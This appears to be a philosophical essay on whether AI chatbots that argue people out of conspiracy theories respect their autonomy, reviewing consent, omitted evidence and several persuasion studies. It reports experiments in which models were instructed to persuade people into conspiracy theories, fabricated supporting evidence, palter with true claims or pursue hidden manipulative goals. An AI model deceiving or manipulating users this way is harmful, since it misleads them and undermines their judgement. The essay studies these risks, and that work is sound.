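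Debunkers face the same temptation. Someone arguing that fire brought down 7 World Trade Center might leave out the building's brief free fall, for fear that people would misread it. Breakey's objection can be put like this:

1. People in a discussion normally expect to judge the question on all the evidence they would consider relevant, and have not agreed to anything less.
2. A persuader who secretly withholds some of it, because she expects them to misjudge it, replaces their judgement with her own.
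3. This disrespects both their consent and their entitlement to reach their own conclusions.
4. It therefore wrongs them, even if the claim is true and every argument she gives is sound.

He proposes a "sunlight test". If Anna told Bob that she was leaving out facts he might find relevant, her case would lose much of its force, because her method works only while he doesn't know about it.

The objection does not apply to every omission. Nobody has to mention everything, and a persuader with little time may reasonably choose the strongest points. Jurors know courts keep some evidence from them, and customers know salespeople praise their own products. A scientist need not bring up pseudoscience, because listeners should not expect it. So people who think they are getting a balanced account have a stronger complaint than people who know they are listening to an advocate.

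Stephen John's work on science communication suggests the most serious reply. John argues that because many people idealise science, they wrongly start to doubt well-established results when they learn about normal but untidy practices, such as leaving out some data. If full openness leads people away from the truth, experts may serve them better by being less open.

Breakey answers that John treats people's beliefs as instruments to adjust instead of as part of someone who deserves respect. McKenna answers more practically that, on John's own analysis, many sceptics already suspect scientists of making claims to serve their own interests, and concealment gives them evidence for that suspicion. The danger is greater with conspiracy theories, which usually claim that somebody is hiding the facts. A person who later discovers the concealed fact may return to the theory more confident than before.

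McKenna's answer works only if people are likely to discover the concealment. If they never do, the case against it depends on Breakey's principle, which people who care only about accurate beliefs may not accept. But even they should hesitate to hide contrary evidence. Breakey points out that persuaders tend to overestimate their own rationality, and someone who hides evidence also loses the chance to hear the listener's response to it. Breakey does allow that hiding evidence might be justified in rare emergencies with very high stakes.

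### Arguments in bulk

These objections all concern what one persuader does to an audience. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, worries more about what AI persuasion could do to the "marketplace of arguments", the supply of arguments that a society uses to discuss important questions. McKenna sets aside liars who use AI and asks what could be wrong when the arguments are genuine and the people behind the system endorse the conclusion. It would be strange to call someone irrational for accepting a good argument just because a machine produced it. People also write unreliable arguments, so AI's mistakes alone don't show that people should trust it less.

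The argument from the marketplace has two main premises. The first is that people need a fair sample of the arguments on different sides to think well about a disputed question, and they depend on others to supply it. The second is that AI can produce arguments in enormous quantities at little cost, but only a few companies have the resources to build the most capable systems. Those companies could therefore end up deciding which arguments most people hear, even if their intentions were good and each argument was sound.

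AI makes arguments easier for everyone to produce, including critics of those companies, which weakens the second premise. Models that anyone can download weaken it further. But if most people rely on a handful of popular products, those products' default answers will still matter a great deal. The argument shows that a conversation could be harmless once and troubling when a company repeats it with 100 million people, but not that a chatbot wrongs the person it is talking to.

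*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if AI becomes extremely persuasive without becoming reliably truthful, people will have less justification for beliefs they form through argument, because a convincing argument will no longer be a good sign of a true conclusion. The bunking experiments give some support to this concern, since models that were free to lie moved people about as effectively toward conspiracy beliefs as away from them. The standard view relies on the listener's judgement, so it offers less reassurance when listeners can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

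### Does correcting a false belief restore autonomy?

So far, autonomy has been a reason for restraint, but it can also be a reason to persuade. Mitchell and Douglas note that, on some views, people need a more or less accurate picture of their situation to act autonomously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, and that this reduces one form of autonomy. These ideas support an argument in favour of correction:

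1. People have less control over their lives when they misunderstand their situation, because they are less able to achieve their own ends.
2. Someone who believes a false conspiracy theory misunderstands their situation.
3. Correcting the belief removes that misunderstanding.
4. Correcting the belief can therefore increase the person's autonomy.

The argument is convincing in some cases. Suppose a mother wants her child to be healthy but refuses a vaccine because she believes that officials are hiding its dangers. Her false belief makes her work against her own aim. The argument is much less convincing for someone who thinks that NASA faked the moon landings, since this belief rarely affects anything they are trying to do.

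Sarah Buss would reject the first premise. She argues that deceived and manipulated people still make their own choices, so the wrong done to them has relatively little to do with autonomy. If deception doesn't reduce autonomy, undoing its effects can't restore autonomy. The disagreement is partly about what "autonomy" means. The mother can still choose, as Buss says, but she can't choose effectively. It seems reasonable to call that a loss of some kind of autonomy, as long as we distinguish it from epistemic autonomy, which concerns how she forms her beliefs.

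That distinction affects which methods the argument justifies. Suppose someone secretly puts a pill in the mother's coffee that replaces her false belief about the vaccine with a true one. All the argument's premises still hold, because she now understands the vaccine correctly and can protect her child as she always wanted to. Yet she had no part in the change, could not explain it, and is no better prepared for the next false rumour. Whoever gave her the pill corrected her belief but ignored her standing to assess the question herself. A gain in one kind of autonomy does not show that we were entitled to override the other.

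In a less fanciful example from the Encyclopedia, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would say that Irving did the right thing overall, but they might add that he should have used an honest method if he had one. If so, helping someone live by their own decisions can outweigh the wrong of manipulating them without removing it.

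This makes it crucial whether an honest method is available. In *Just the Facts*, evidence and reasoning were far more effective against conspiracy beliefs than emotional appeals, so an honest method seems to be available and to work better. A debunker can therefore seldom claim, as Irving might, that nothing else would have worked.

Some methods are harder to classify than a pill or an argument. McKenna discusses Dan Kahan's proposal to present climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for business innovation. McKenna thinks this can remove a block that kept people from appreciating the scientific evidence, so those who then change their minds do so rationally. Gorin describes a doctor who words the options so that a severely depressed patient will make the choice that fits her own considered judgement. The wording replaces reasoning that the depression has made difficult. Both methods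 may benefit people, but Kahan's helps them assess the evidence, while the doctor's gets the right result without that assessment. The argument from correction supports Kahan's method much more strongly. The doctor's method needs the further justification that the patient can't easily reason for herself at the moment, which is not true of most people who believe a conspiracy theory.

Breakey cites David Godden's distinction between a person's epistemic situation, which includes how accurate their beliefs are, and their epistemic agency, which is their capacity to reason and inquire. An intervention can improve someone's epistemic situation but damage their agency. Godden thinks interfering with someone's beliefs for their own good is justified only if it strengthens their reasoning enough for them to understand and endorse the interference later. Breakey thinks a long education could do this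 for a child but doubts that a single manipulation could.

Endorsement alone would be too weak a test, because someone who has been thoroughly fooled may be delighted with the result. People who come to believe a conspiracy theory are often grateful to whoever introduced them to it. Godden's test also requires that the person has become better at judging. An argument that someone has understood can pass this test, at least modestly, because they can return to the argument later and look for mistakes.

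Giving reasons also offers some protection when the persuader is wrong. A sincere persuader with a false belief will be just as confident about "restoring" people's autonomy as one with a true belief. If the persuader has to give reasons, the listener at least has a chance to notice the error, which is lost if the persuader may use any effective means. So, except perhaps in emergencies, the argument from correction justifies only methods that leave people able to assess what they hear.

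### Six conditions

The philosophers discussed here would probably have few objections to a persuader who met all six conditions below, but they disagree about which ones are necessary.

- Accurate content is the least controversial, although Daphne's true statements about the shop show that it isn't sufficient. The main dispute is about honest mistakes. A persuader who passes on a falsehood in good faith has not given a reason in Mitchell and Douglas's sense, but has not manipulated anyone on Noggle's 1996 account.

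- Openness about the aim matters most to those who define manipulation as hidden influence. Mitchell and Douglas's four conditions do not include it. Nor is it enough, because a nagging teenager is perfectly open.

- Fair treatment of contrary evidence is essential for Breakey, unless the listener has good reason to expect a one-sided case. John would let experts simplify or omit things that would lead people away from the truth. A reasonable middle position is that persuaders may leave out evidence because it is minor or time is short, but not because they are afraid of what the listener will make of it.

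- Consent removes much of Tsai's objection, since people who ask for arguments have shown that they are ready to hear them. It is less clear how much they need to know when they agree. Breakey would say that agreeing to a discussion does not mean agreeing to hear half of the evidence.

- Room to answer back is not necessary for rational persuasion as Mitchell and Douglas define it, or no book could rationally persuade anyone. Breakey gives it more weight, because respecting people as thinkers includes being willing to learn from them. It also lets listeners ask about whatever the persuader left out.

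- The persuader's own responsiveness to reasons divides the accounts most sharply. For Klenk and Mills, persuaders who don't care whether their reasons are good are already manipulating people, even if the reasons happen to be good. Those who look only at the effect on the listener can ignore the persuader's attitude. It is also the hardest condition to apply to a language model, which may have no attitudes at all. McKenna avoids the problem by treating the people who deploy the model as the persuaders, in which case we should ask whether they would have given it different instructions if the evidence had pointed the other way.

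## Did the chatbots leave people free to judge for themselves?

Participants in the 2024 study could reject everything the model told them, and most still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Whether the conversations respected participants' judgement depends on what they had agreed to, what they knew about the AI's instructions, and how the AI treated their objections. Accuracy is the condition philosophers dispute least, and the model did well on it in a small check, but the other conditions are harder to assess.

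### What people knew and had agreed to

Costello and colleagues obtained informed consent from all participants, and an MIT ethics committee exempted the studies as minimal-risk research. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers told participants before the conversation that they would be talking to an advanced AI. They did this even though it might weaken the effect, since earlier studies had mostly found that people listen less to corrections and advice labelled as coming from an AI.

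The researchers don't report telling participants in the 2024 study what the AI was trying to do. It's fairly clear that they didn't, because in their follow-up experiment they treat a warning about the AI's aim as a change from the 2024 procedure. Participants could work out the aim from the AI's first reply, which argued against what they had just written. But by then they had agreed to take part and described their belief in detail, and agreeing to discuss a belief doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to let a program try to remove it.

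Participants had rated their confidence in a survey, and the software passed this rating to the model, whereas an opponent in an ordinary argument would have to guess it. The paper doesn't mention telling participants that the model would receive the rating. Having it probably made the model little more persuasive, since personal information added very little to persuasion in the large British study of political issues, but the researchers could easily have disclosed it.

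After the studies, the researchers debriefed participants about the limitations of generative AI. People would presumably want this information before deciding how far to believe a chatbot. It is unclear whether the debriefing came before the two-month follow-up, so we can't tell whether participants kept their new beliefs after being reminded that language models make mistakes.

Anyone could leave by closing the browser. Of the 1,190 people who began Study 1, 86 quit before the conversation. Few dropped out later (1.8% in Study 1 and 3.7% in Study 2), and people who argued about their theory were no more likely to do so than people who chatted about pets or firefighters. If the debunking had felt like badgering, more of the people who argued about their theory should have left. But participants were paid for the survey, which took about half an hour, and some may have sat through an irritating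 argument to get the money.

Even incomplete consent is much better than none. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) contrast this kind of research with an experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, in which researchers used chatbots to persuade people without permission and against the forum's terms of use.

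Wardle and colleagues also raise a privacy problem. The 2024 researchers published the conversations of all participants, including those they excluded from the analysis. They removed personal information, but a detailed account of someone's beliefs and experiences can sometimes identify them even without a name.

### An argument with a fixed conclusion

The system prompt was a template with a blank for the conspiracy theory, so the researchers had decided what the model should conclude before they knew the claim. The model was instructed to persuade each person that the theory was unsupported, "based on their own reasoning". That phrase counts in the design's favour because it directed the model to the person's own thinking. But the prompt included no instruction to mention good evidence for the theory or to admit when the person was right.

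Breakey objects to persuaders who secretly leave out facts because they fear how listeners will interpret those facts. The conversation opened with participants' own written reasons, so the model couldn't easily hide the evidence that mattered most to them. It could still have left out other evidence, and nobody checked whether it did. Describing the model as an "advanced AI" makes this more of a concern, because the phrase suggests an impartial expert more than an advocate.

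Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate the persuasive strategies in the transcripts. By its ratings, the chatbot used evidence-based alternative explanations extensively in 83% of conversations and encouraged critical thinking at least moderately in 99%. The researchers caution that they had not validated these ratings. A model could easily count a sentence that recommends critical thinking as an example of critical thinking.

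Participants had three chances to reply, and the model answered their objections. But its instructions did not provide for changing its conclusion if someone raised a good enough objection. People could test the model's case, which is valuable, but they did not have the kind of partner Breakey asks for, who is open to learning from them.

The truth of the theory seems to have mattered anyway. In Study 2, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo rate each theory's plausibility and compared the effects. These results predate the 2026 correction.

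| Plausibility of the theory | Share of participants | Change in belief compared with the control group (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating | 30.3% | −16.3 | −21.2 to −11.4 |
| Second-highest rating | 5.9% | −5.5 | −14.4 to +3.6 |
| Highest rating (all real plots) | 1.2% | +6.5 | −39.4 to +52.5 |

The model received the same instructions in every conversation. Perhaps it argued less convincingly against more plausible theories, or perhaps people defended those theories better. Either explanation would be reassuring, though the two groups of more plausible theories are small. The result also depends on GPT-4 Turbo's judgment of what is plausible. If it wrongly judged a theory absurd, this pattern would not protect people from being talked out of it.

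There is less evidence that people became better judges of conspiracy theories in general. In Study 1, participants also rated their belief in three real conspiracies, including the tobacco industry's. After the debunking conversation, the gap between their belief in these and in the false theories on the list was 1.5 points wider than in the control group, but the interval just included zero. The conversations made people more sceptical of false theories but did not clearly improve their ability to recognise true ones.

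### When people knew the AI's aim

Nautilus' *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed* (2025) describes a follow-up in which participants knew that the AI would try to talk them out of their theory, and tried to convince it in return. This is the eight-version experiment in *Just the Facts*, but Costello and colleagues tested the warning and the debate on separate groups. Each lowered belief by about as much as the standard conversation.

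The conversations could evidently reduce conspiracy beliefs without hiding that aim. This is an important defence of them, especially for philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence. It also makes it harder to justify not telling participants the aim in 2024, because the researchers could probably have disclosed it with little loss of effect.

Rand suggested a practical use for the finding when he told MIT Sloan that someone could post invitations on Reddit to "Debate the AI or try to convince the AI that you're right." People who accepted would know they were entering an argument, so their consent would be better informed than that of the 2024 participants. But the invitation is fair only if the AI can be convinced. In *Just the Facts*, the researchers changed what they told the debaters but still instructed the model to persuade them.

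The experiment is weaker evidence about hidden influence than it may seem. People in the standard group also discovered the aim as soon as they read the first reply, so the experiment compared people who knew the aim beforehand with people who learned it a minute or two into the conversation. The sample was also too small to rule out that the warning substantially reduced the effect.

Knowing a persuader's aim is also different from knowing its methods. A customer knows that a car dealer wants to make a sale but may not know that the gearbox is faulty. The warning to participants didn't cover what the model might leave out, which is the concern of Breakey's sunlight test. Researchers could run that test by showing people the system prompt and the best evidence the model had omitted, then asking for another rating. In their 2024 paper, Costello and colleagues suggest disclosing the prompt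 as one way to encourage people to use such chatbots, so they evidently don't think it needs to be hidden.

People do respond to some warnings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people were less likely to call a chatbot persuasive after researchers led them to see it as politically biased (*d* = −0.31). They also became less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (*d* = −0.20), and their trust in chatbots fell slightly (*d* = −0.10).

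One explanation is that people distinguish an opponent from an unreliable source. This would be sensible, since someone can argue hard for a conclusion and still be honest, whereas a biased source may have selected the evidence. But an accusation of bias, even an unfair one, may also make people discount accurate arguments. Disclosure is therefore most useful when it gives people specific information about their conversation, such as the model's instructions and sources.

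### The people who resisted

Average results don't show much about what it was like to argue with the chatbot. Brown, Wardle and Scales reanalysed the public transcripts of the 2024 study, which include about 1.4 million words from the chatbot. They used statistical modelling and close reading to study how people assessed the chatbot, engaged with it and pushed back. They report that resistance played a central role among the people most invested in their theory.

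Some participants treated the chatbot as a naive person. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it accepted whatever anyone told it, and a third objected that official government sources did not prove transparency. Psychologists usually study how seeing human qualities in computers leads people to trust them, but here the chatbot's apparent naivety gave people a reason to reject what it told them.

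Others were angry. "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses," wrote one participant, who then told the chatbot to take a hike. Some argued that liberals had programmed all AI chatbots. But a participant who had asked about the Illuminati, a supposed secret society that controls the world, wrote that the chatbot's response was the first they had ever received that "made real, logical, sense".

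The reanalysis is compatible with the average fall in belief, because a group's average can fall that far while some members stay as convinced as before or become more so. Costello and colleagues had already found a smaller effect among people who considered their theory very important. In a further analysis of how the effect varied with people's other characteristics, their estimates for those who called their theory "extremely important" ranged from a fall of 4.5 points to one of 17.7, with a median of 9.7.

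Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversations may have strengthened the beliefs of people who resisted. The concern is reasonable, but transcripts alone can't confirm it, because they don't show what those people would have believed without the conversation. The angry quotations also come from participants who said they were unconvinced, and the article doesn't report how many reacted this way.

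The resistance is partly a good sign for autonomy, because people could tell the chatbot it was wrong and keep their belief. Some of their objections were also relevant. If a chatbot relies on official sources to answer someone who distrusts officials, that person can reasonably ask for independent evidence.

Ideally, the people who resist most would be those with the best reasons, and being invested in a theory is not a reason to think it true. Someone who writes "I can't argue with a computer" has kept their belief without feeling that they got a fair hearing. The participants who gave in are even harder to interpret, because a short, polite agreement could come from someone who had weighed the argument or from someone who was tired of it.

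Wardle and colleagues also noticed that the chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. Without being instructed to, it asked open questions, affirmed what people said, reflected it back to them and summarised it. These techniques can help people think, but they can also make people feel they reached a conclusion themselves when the other party chose it in advance. The researchers in the 2024 study had chosen the conclusion, so this risk is worth considering, though it is less worrying given the later finding that rapport alone persuades few people.

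### Does a lasting change show that people endorse it?

Costello and colleagues argue that the lasting effect, together with the changes in other beliefs and intentions, suggests that participants "seriously considered and internalized the AI's arguments". If so, people had made the new belief their own. The argument from durability can be set out in four steps:

1. In two months, people have many opportunities to look things up, talk to friends and come across the theory again.
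2. A change of mind produced by pressure or a passing impression would probably fade during that time.
3. The average change did not fade.
4. Participants had therefore probably accepted the arguments on reflection.

The second step is plausible, and the result counts against the worst interpretations. If the chatbot had only worn participants down or charmed them for eight minutes, their belief should have recovered at least somewhat, since many had believed their theory strongly and presumably still remembered their reasons for it.

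The weakness is that participants may not have used their opportunity to reflect. Most people have little reason to think about the moon landings in a given month. A belief may last because nobody has challenged it, and a person may repeat a rating without remembering a single argument. In the follow-ups, participants rated the same beliefs again. Also asking them why they held their current views and whether they had checked anything the AI told them would have given better evidence of whether they endorsed those views.

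A more serious objection is that false beliefs can last just as long. Many participants had held their conspiracy theories for years before the experiment, and conspiracy beliefs change little from month to month. If a belief's durability were enough to show that a person endorsed it on reflection, the participants would already have endorsed their theories in this way, and the researchers would have been trying to override that judgement. Anyone who defends the conversations on these grounds has to explain why durability shows reflective endorsement of the new belief but not of the old one.

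Chatbots can also create false beliefs, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues showed in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the first version of their bunking paper. If some of those beliefs had lasted two months, we would not conclude that the deception had respected people's autonomy.

Durability is therefore weak evidence of endorsement. It makes some bad explanations for the change less likely, but people can keep a new belief without having examined it. Godden's test is more demanding because it requires understanding and better judgement as well as approval. Researchers could come closer to applying it by showing participants the full system prompt two months later and asking whether they were glad to have had the conversation. Their approval would not be conclusive, but objections from many of them would be important.

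### A chatbot that only asks questions

A chatbot could avoid some of these problems by not arguing. Street epistemologists ask people how they arrived at a belief and how reliable their method was, instead of debating whether the belief is true. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot called Chip on GPT-4 to do this. They asked 2,036 Americans to rate their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, then picked a theory that each believer agreed with, preferably one rated around 8.

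One group talked with Chip for about five minutes. A second group wrote down their reservations about the theory, and a third wrote down their reasons for believing it. A fourth wrote down reservations about an ordinary claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Belief fell in all four groups, with no significant differences between them.

Chip added almost nothing to the effect of writing alone. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, talking with Chip lowered belief by only about 0.03 points more on the 11-point scale than listing reasons in *favour* of the theory. Listing reservations lowered belief by about 0.24 points more than talking with Chip, though this difference could be due to chance.

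Meyer and colleagues think that reflection weakens beliefs because people discover that they understand less than they had assumed. That may be right, but the ratings might have fallen without any reflection. The researchers had selected people with high first ratings, which tend to fall somewhat on a second rating, and no group simply rated its theory twice. This explanation is hard to dismiss because ratings showed the same fall after people had listed reasons supporting their theory. The second rating came immediately after the task, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

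As with the debunking chatbot, the most committed people were the hardest to persuade. The researchers found no significant change among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, or among those who said it was extremely important that their view was accurate. The researchers suspect that people in the second group were expressing confidence that they were already right.

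Meyer and colleagues argue that their approach respects autonomy and avoids manipulation. The consent form supports this claim because it told people that Chip would only ask questions, without stating facts or opinions, and that they could withdraw at any time and still receive a small reward. A chatbot that states no facts also has little chance to mislead people with false ones.

But Chip was not neutral. It was instructed to "gently guide" people to see possible contradictions in their beliefs. It was also instructed to end with a summary highlighting where the person had shown willingness to reconsider, but was not asked to highlight where they had stood firm. The part of the consent form about Chip described a discussion of the person's opinions and did not mention this guidance. Chip was also instructed to "avoid a paternalistic vibe", which is more about how the conversation feels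 than whether it is paternalistic.

Questions can also weaken any belief, including a true one. Ratings of the food claims fell about as much as ratings of the conspiracy theories, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to undermine accurate beliefs. The 2024 chatbot's effect, by contrast, was largest for the least plausible theories. A method that leaves more of the reasoning to the person may distinguish less well between true and false beliefs, because it raises doubts without giving people new evidence to resolve them.

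In one published conversation, a participant began by asking Chip whether the government was hiding cures for profit, and Chip moved on to its script without answering. Another participant, whom the researchers call Francis, believed that someone had murdered the financier Jeffrey Epstein to protect his criminal network, but promised to accept the official explanation if given undeniable proof. Chip praised this openness and asked its next question. Refusing to tell people what to think can be respectful, but withholding relevant information from someone who has asked for it is much harder to defend.

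### Facts without a conversation

A fact sheet gives people the evidence that Chip withheld and lets them work out what it means for their theory. They can read it at their own speed, check the sources and stop whenever they like. Everyone receives the same text, so outsiders can inspect it for errors and omissions, which is much harder with thousands of private conversations.

A fact sheet may not answer a person's actual reasons for believing a theory. That may be why, after the attempt on Trump's life, Costello, Rabb and colleagues found their fact sheet much less effective than the conversation. But Meyer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on genetically modified food in which a chatbot had no more effect than a list of the same arguments. Perhaps people's objections to such food are predictable enough for one list to cover most of them, while believers in a conspiracy theory rely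 on more varied evidence.

People can't learn facts they don't have by reflection alone, such as that a rod held out the flag on the moon. But they don't need an eight-minute argument to learn them. In *Just the Facts*, a single message that answered people's reasons had most of the conversation's effect. If such a message stated its aim, linked to its sources and included the best evidence for the conspiracy theory, readers could check it in their own time and return with questions. Researchers have yet to test whether a message like this would still persuade them.

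## How can beneficial influence be told apart from a capacity to manipulate?

In the bunking experiments, GPT-4o talked some people out of a conspiracy theory and others into one, and both groups found it helpful. So the size of an effect and people's opinion of the chatbot are not enough to tell good influence from bad. Five other tests look more promising. We could ask whether the model's conclusion was true, whether each of its claims was true, and whether its methods were legitimate. We could also ask whether people would still accept the result after learning exactly what the model had done, and whether the model would have failed to persuade them if the theory had been true.

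### Is the conclusion true?

Debunking nearly always passes this test. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used an AI with web access to check the theories that participants in the bunking experiments had named. It rated 91% of them false and 2% true, with the rest in between. A model that argued against every theory would therefore almost always have been right.

Whether people end up with true beliefs matters, but it doesn't show how they got there. In the first bunking experiment, where GPT-4o had no safeguards and was allowed to lie, 11.8% of the checkable claims it made *against* conspiracy theories were false. Some people may have moved toward the truth because of evidence the model made up.

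A true conclusion in one conversation is also weak evidence that the next conclusion will be true. A persuader who picked sides by tossing a coin would be right half the time. And the test only works if someone already knows the answer, so it doesn't help with open questions such as the origin of COVID-19.

### Is every claim true?

Checking individual claims is more informative, and it catches outright fabrication. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues fact-checked only concrete claims relevant to the theory under discussion, about 12 or 13 per conversation. The scores were lower than in January, especially for bunking. When standard GPT-4o was free to lie, 22.8% of its bunking claims were false, compared with 4.5% of its debunking claims.

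When the researchers told the model to be accurate, the share of false claims was almost the same whether it argued for a conspiracy theory (bunking) or against one (debunking), at 5.9% and 4.0% respectively. Yet bunking still raised belief by 4.55 points. Checking whether each claim is true also fails to detect paltering, which is the use of true statements to lead someone to a false conclusion.

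Accuracy scores can even rank conversations that led people toward false theories above conversations that led people away from them. On a scale from 0 to 100, truth-constrained bunking averaged 85.6, while debunking by the GPT-4o without safeguards averaged 77.2.

The researchers distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion it supports. Accurate claims are a sensible minimum requirement, but they don't show that an argument is honest.

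### Were the methods legitimate?

A test that looks at the methods of persuasion can be applied without knowing which side is right. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives a detailed version. The paper calls an AI's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine people's control over their decisions or the quality of those decisions.

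They also distinguish process harm, which comes from the manipulation itself even if the person ends up no worse off, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person goes on to believe or do. On this account, rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, someone might follow good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

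El-Sayed and colleagues sort the ways AI can persuade into six groups and rank them by their risk of process harm:

- The highest risk comes from deception and from manipulative strategies such as fearmongering and gaslighting.
- The intermediate groups are seeming human, building trust and rapport, and altering the choices or information that people see, which includes cherry-picking.
- Personalisation carries the lowest risk, because giving people the reasons that matter to them can be part of reasoning with them.

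The 2024 chatbot does well by this ranking because it tailored its arguments, was polite, and made claims that the fact-checker found almost nothing wrong with. But a truth-constrained bunking model would do nearly as well. It also tailored its arguments and said little that was false, so its main fault would be cherry-picking, which is only in the middle of the ranking.

That ranking seems too low when the missing facts would change a reasonable person's mind. El-Sayed and colleagues describe deception as instilling false beliefs, so a model that does this with carefully selected facts arguably belongs in the top group. However, they call their ordering "not an exact science" and use it only to decide which safeguards to develop first.

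They also concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice" because many conversations contain both. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and also shame a client about their body. The debunking chatbot's friendliness is a much milder case. Dollman, who tried the public version, found its tone "a little too faux-friendly" and suspected that committed believers would find it patronising.

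Later research by some of the same people tested whether manipulative methods predict how much a model changes people's minds. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards, which also favoured one side.

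The researchers counted the manipulative cues in Gemini 3 Pro's messages and measured changes in participants' beliefs. They also asked participants to commit to a course of action, first in principle and then with money. The model could manipulate when told to, and it changed beliefs and behaviour. But the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success, and the results varied between topics and countries.

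Manipulative cues in a model's messages aren't consistently linked to its influence, so developers can't estimate that influence before release by counting cues. A low count doesn't show that a model is unable to mislead people. Checking a model's methods is still useful, because trying to manipulate someone can be wrong even when it fails. But it has to be combined with evidence about how the conversations affect people.

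### Would people accept it after full disclosure?

Someone who has reasoned honestly with people should be able to tell them everything afterwards without losing much of the effect. The corrections that followed the bunking conversations come close to testing this.

In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour began at 49, rose to 99 after a conversation with GPT-4o, and fell to 10 after the correction. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also followed debunking conversations with corrections, and the debunking effect persisted.

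Debunking and bunking initially had effects of similar size, but the effects differed once people knew more. This is good evidence for the test, which distinguishes debunking from bunking much better than participants' ratings of the chatbots did.

However, the researchers combined the disclosure with arguments from a second AI against the false claims. These arguments probably persuaded people in their own right, since disclosure alone should only return belief to about its starting point. Alternatively, people may have reasonably inferred that if a model had to invent evidence for a theory, good evidence for it may be scarce. Without a group that received only the disclosure, we can't tell how much each contributed.

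This kind of correction would also be less effective against paltering, because a model that palters makes few false claims to rebut. A full disclosure would have to list what the model had left out. The researchers measured only what participants believed, not whether they approved of how the model had treated them. And the test works only if someone who knows the whole story is willing to tell it, which a propagandist would not be.

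### Would it have failed if the theory had been true?

A chatbot's influence is sensitive to the truth only if it would have failed, or at least been much weaker, had the conspiracy theory been true. A chatbot that argues equally well against every conspiracy theory, true or false, does not meet this condition. It is like a thermometer stuck at 20°C, which gives the right reading in a room at 20°C but should not be relied on.

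The debunking chatbot's instructions did nothing to ensure that it argued only against false theories. On the public website, according to Dollman, the system message called any theory a visitor described an "epistemically fraught belief". ChatGPT first checked that the visitor had described a conspiracy theory, but not that the theory was false, so MK Ultra, a real CIA program, would have passed.

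Dollman argued with the chatbot about whether COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. The system message had already labelled that belief fraught, though the question is unsettled. Dollman found the model somewhat evasive about particulars until it was asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence against a leak. Any sensitivity to the truth had to come from the model's own knowledge or from the people arguing with it.

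Researchers can't test the same theory as both true and false, so they have to compare false theories with plots that really happened. In Study 2 of the 2024 paper by Costello and colleagues, some participants named real plots, including ECHELON, an electronic surveillance network, and the Gulf of Tonkin incident, which the US government misrepresented before escalating the war in Vietnam. Only about 19 people named one, and the confidence interval for the effect on them extended about 46 points either way.

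The researchers also compared the effect on these people with the effect on everyone else and found a difference of 20.6 points, with an interval from 8.0 to 33.1. This appears to be strong evidence that the chatbot worked only on false theories. However, the difference is oddly much more precise than the estimated effect on real plots. A difference between two estimates is normally at least as uncertain as the less precise of the two.

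The comparison probably got its precision from the larger group, by assuming that people who named real plots varied about as much as everyone else. With perhaps 11 people discussing a real plot and 8 in the control group, the result is encouraging but depends far too heavily on that assumption to show that people wouldn't be talked out of a true belief.

Study 1 had a larger sample but a less direct test, in which participants rated three real plots: MK Ultra, a conspiracy by the tobacco industry, and Operation Northwoods, a 1962 Pentagon proposal to stage attacks and blame Cuba. Debunking widened the gap between belief in these plots and belief in the false theories by an estimated 1.5 points, but this effect was statistically uncertain. Costello and colleagues suggest that people gave similar answers to all the items because the real plots appeared among so many false theories.

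The results suggest that the conversations made people a little more sceptical of conspiracy claims in general, including true ones. Belief in the false theories that nobody had discussed fell by 4.7 points relative to the control group, but the gap between belief in real plots and belief in false theories widened by only 1.5 points. Belief in the real plots must therefore also have fallen, by about 3 points relative to the control group. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from slightly different calculations.

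All these figures predate the September 2026 correction, for which Costello and colleagues recalculated both comparisons. The group in Study 2 that named a real plot is still too small to settle the question, unless its share of participants has changed a great deal.

The refusals in the later experiments look more like truth sensitivity. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. But so few of the theories were true that a model weighing the evidence for each would have behaved almost the same as one with a blanket rule against promoting conspiracy theories. The truth-constrained GPT-4o is slightly better evidence of truth sensitivity, because it sometimes changed sides as it laid out the facts. A proper test would use people who were unsure about real plots and have models argue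 both that the plots happened and that they didn't.

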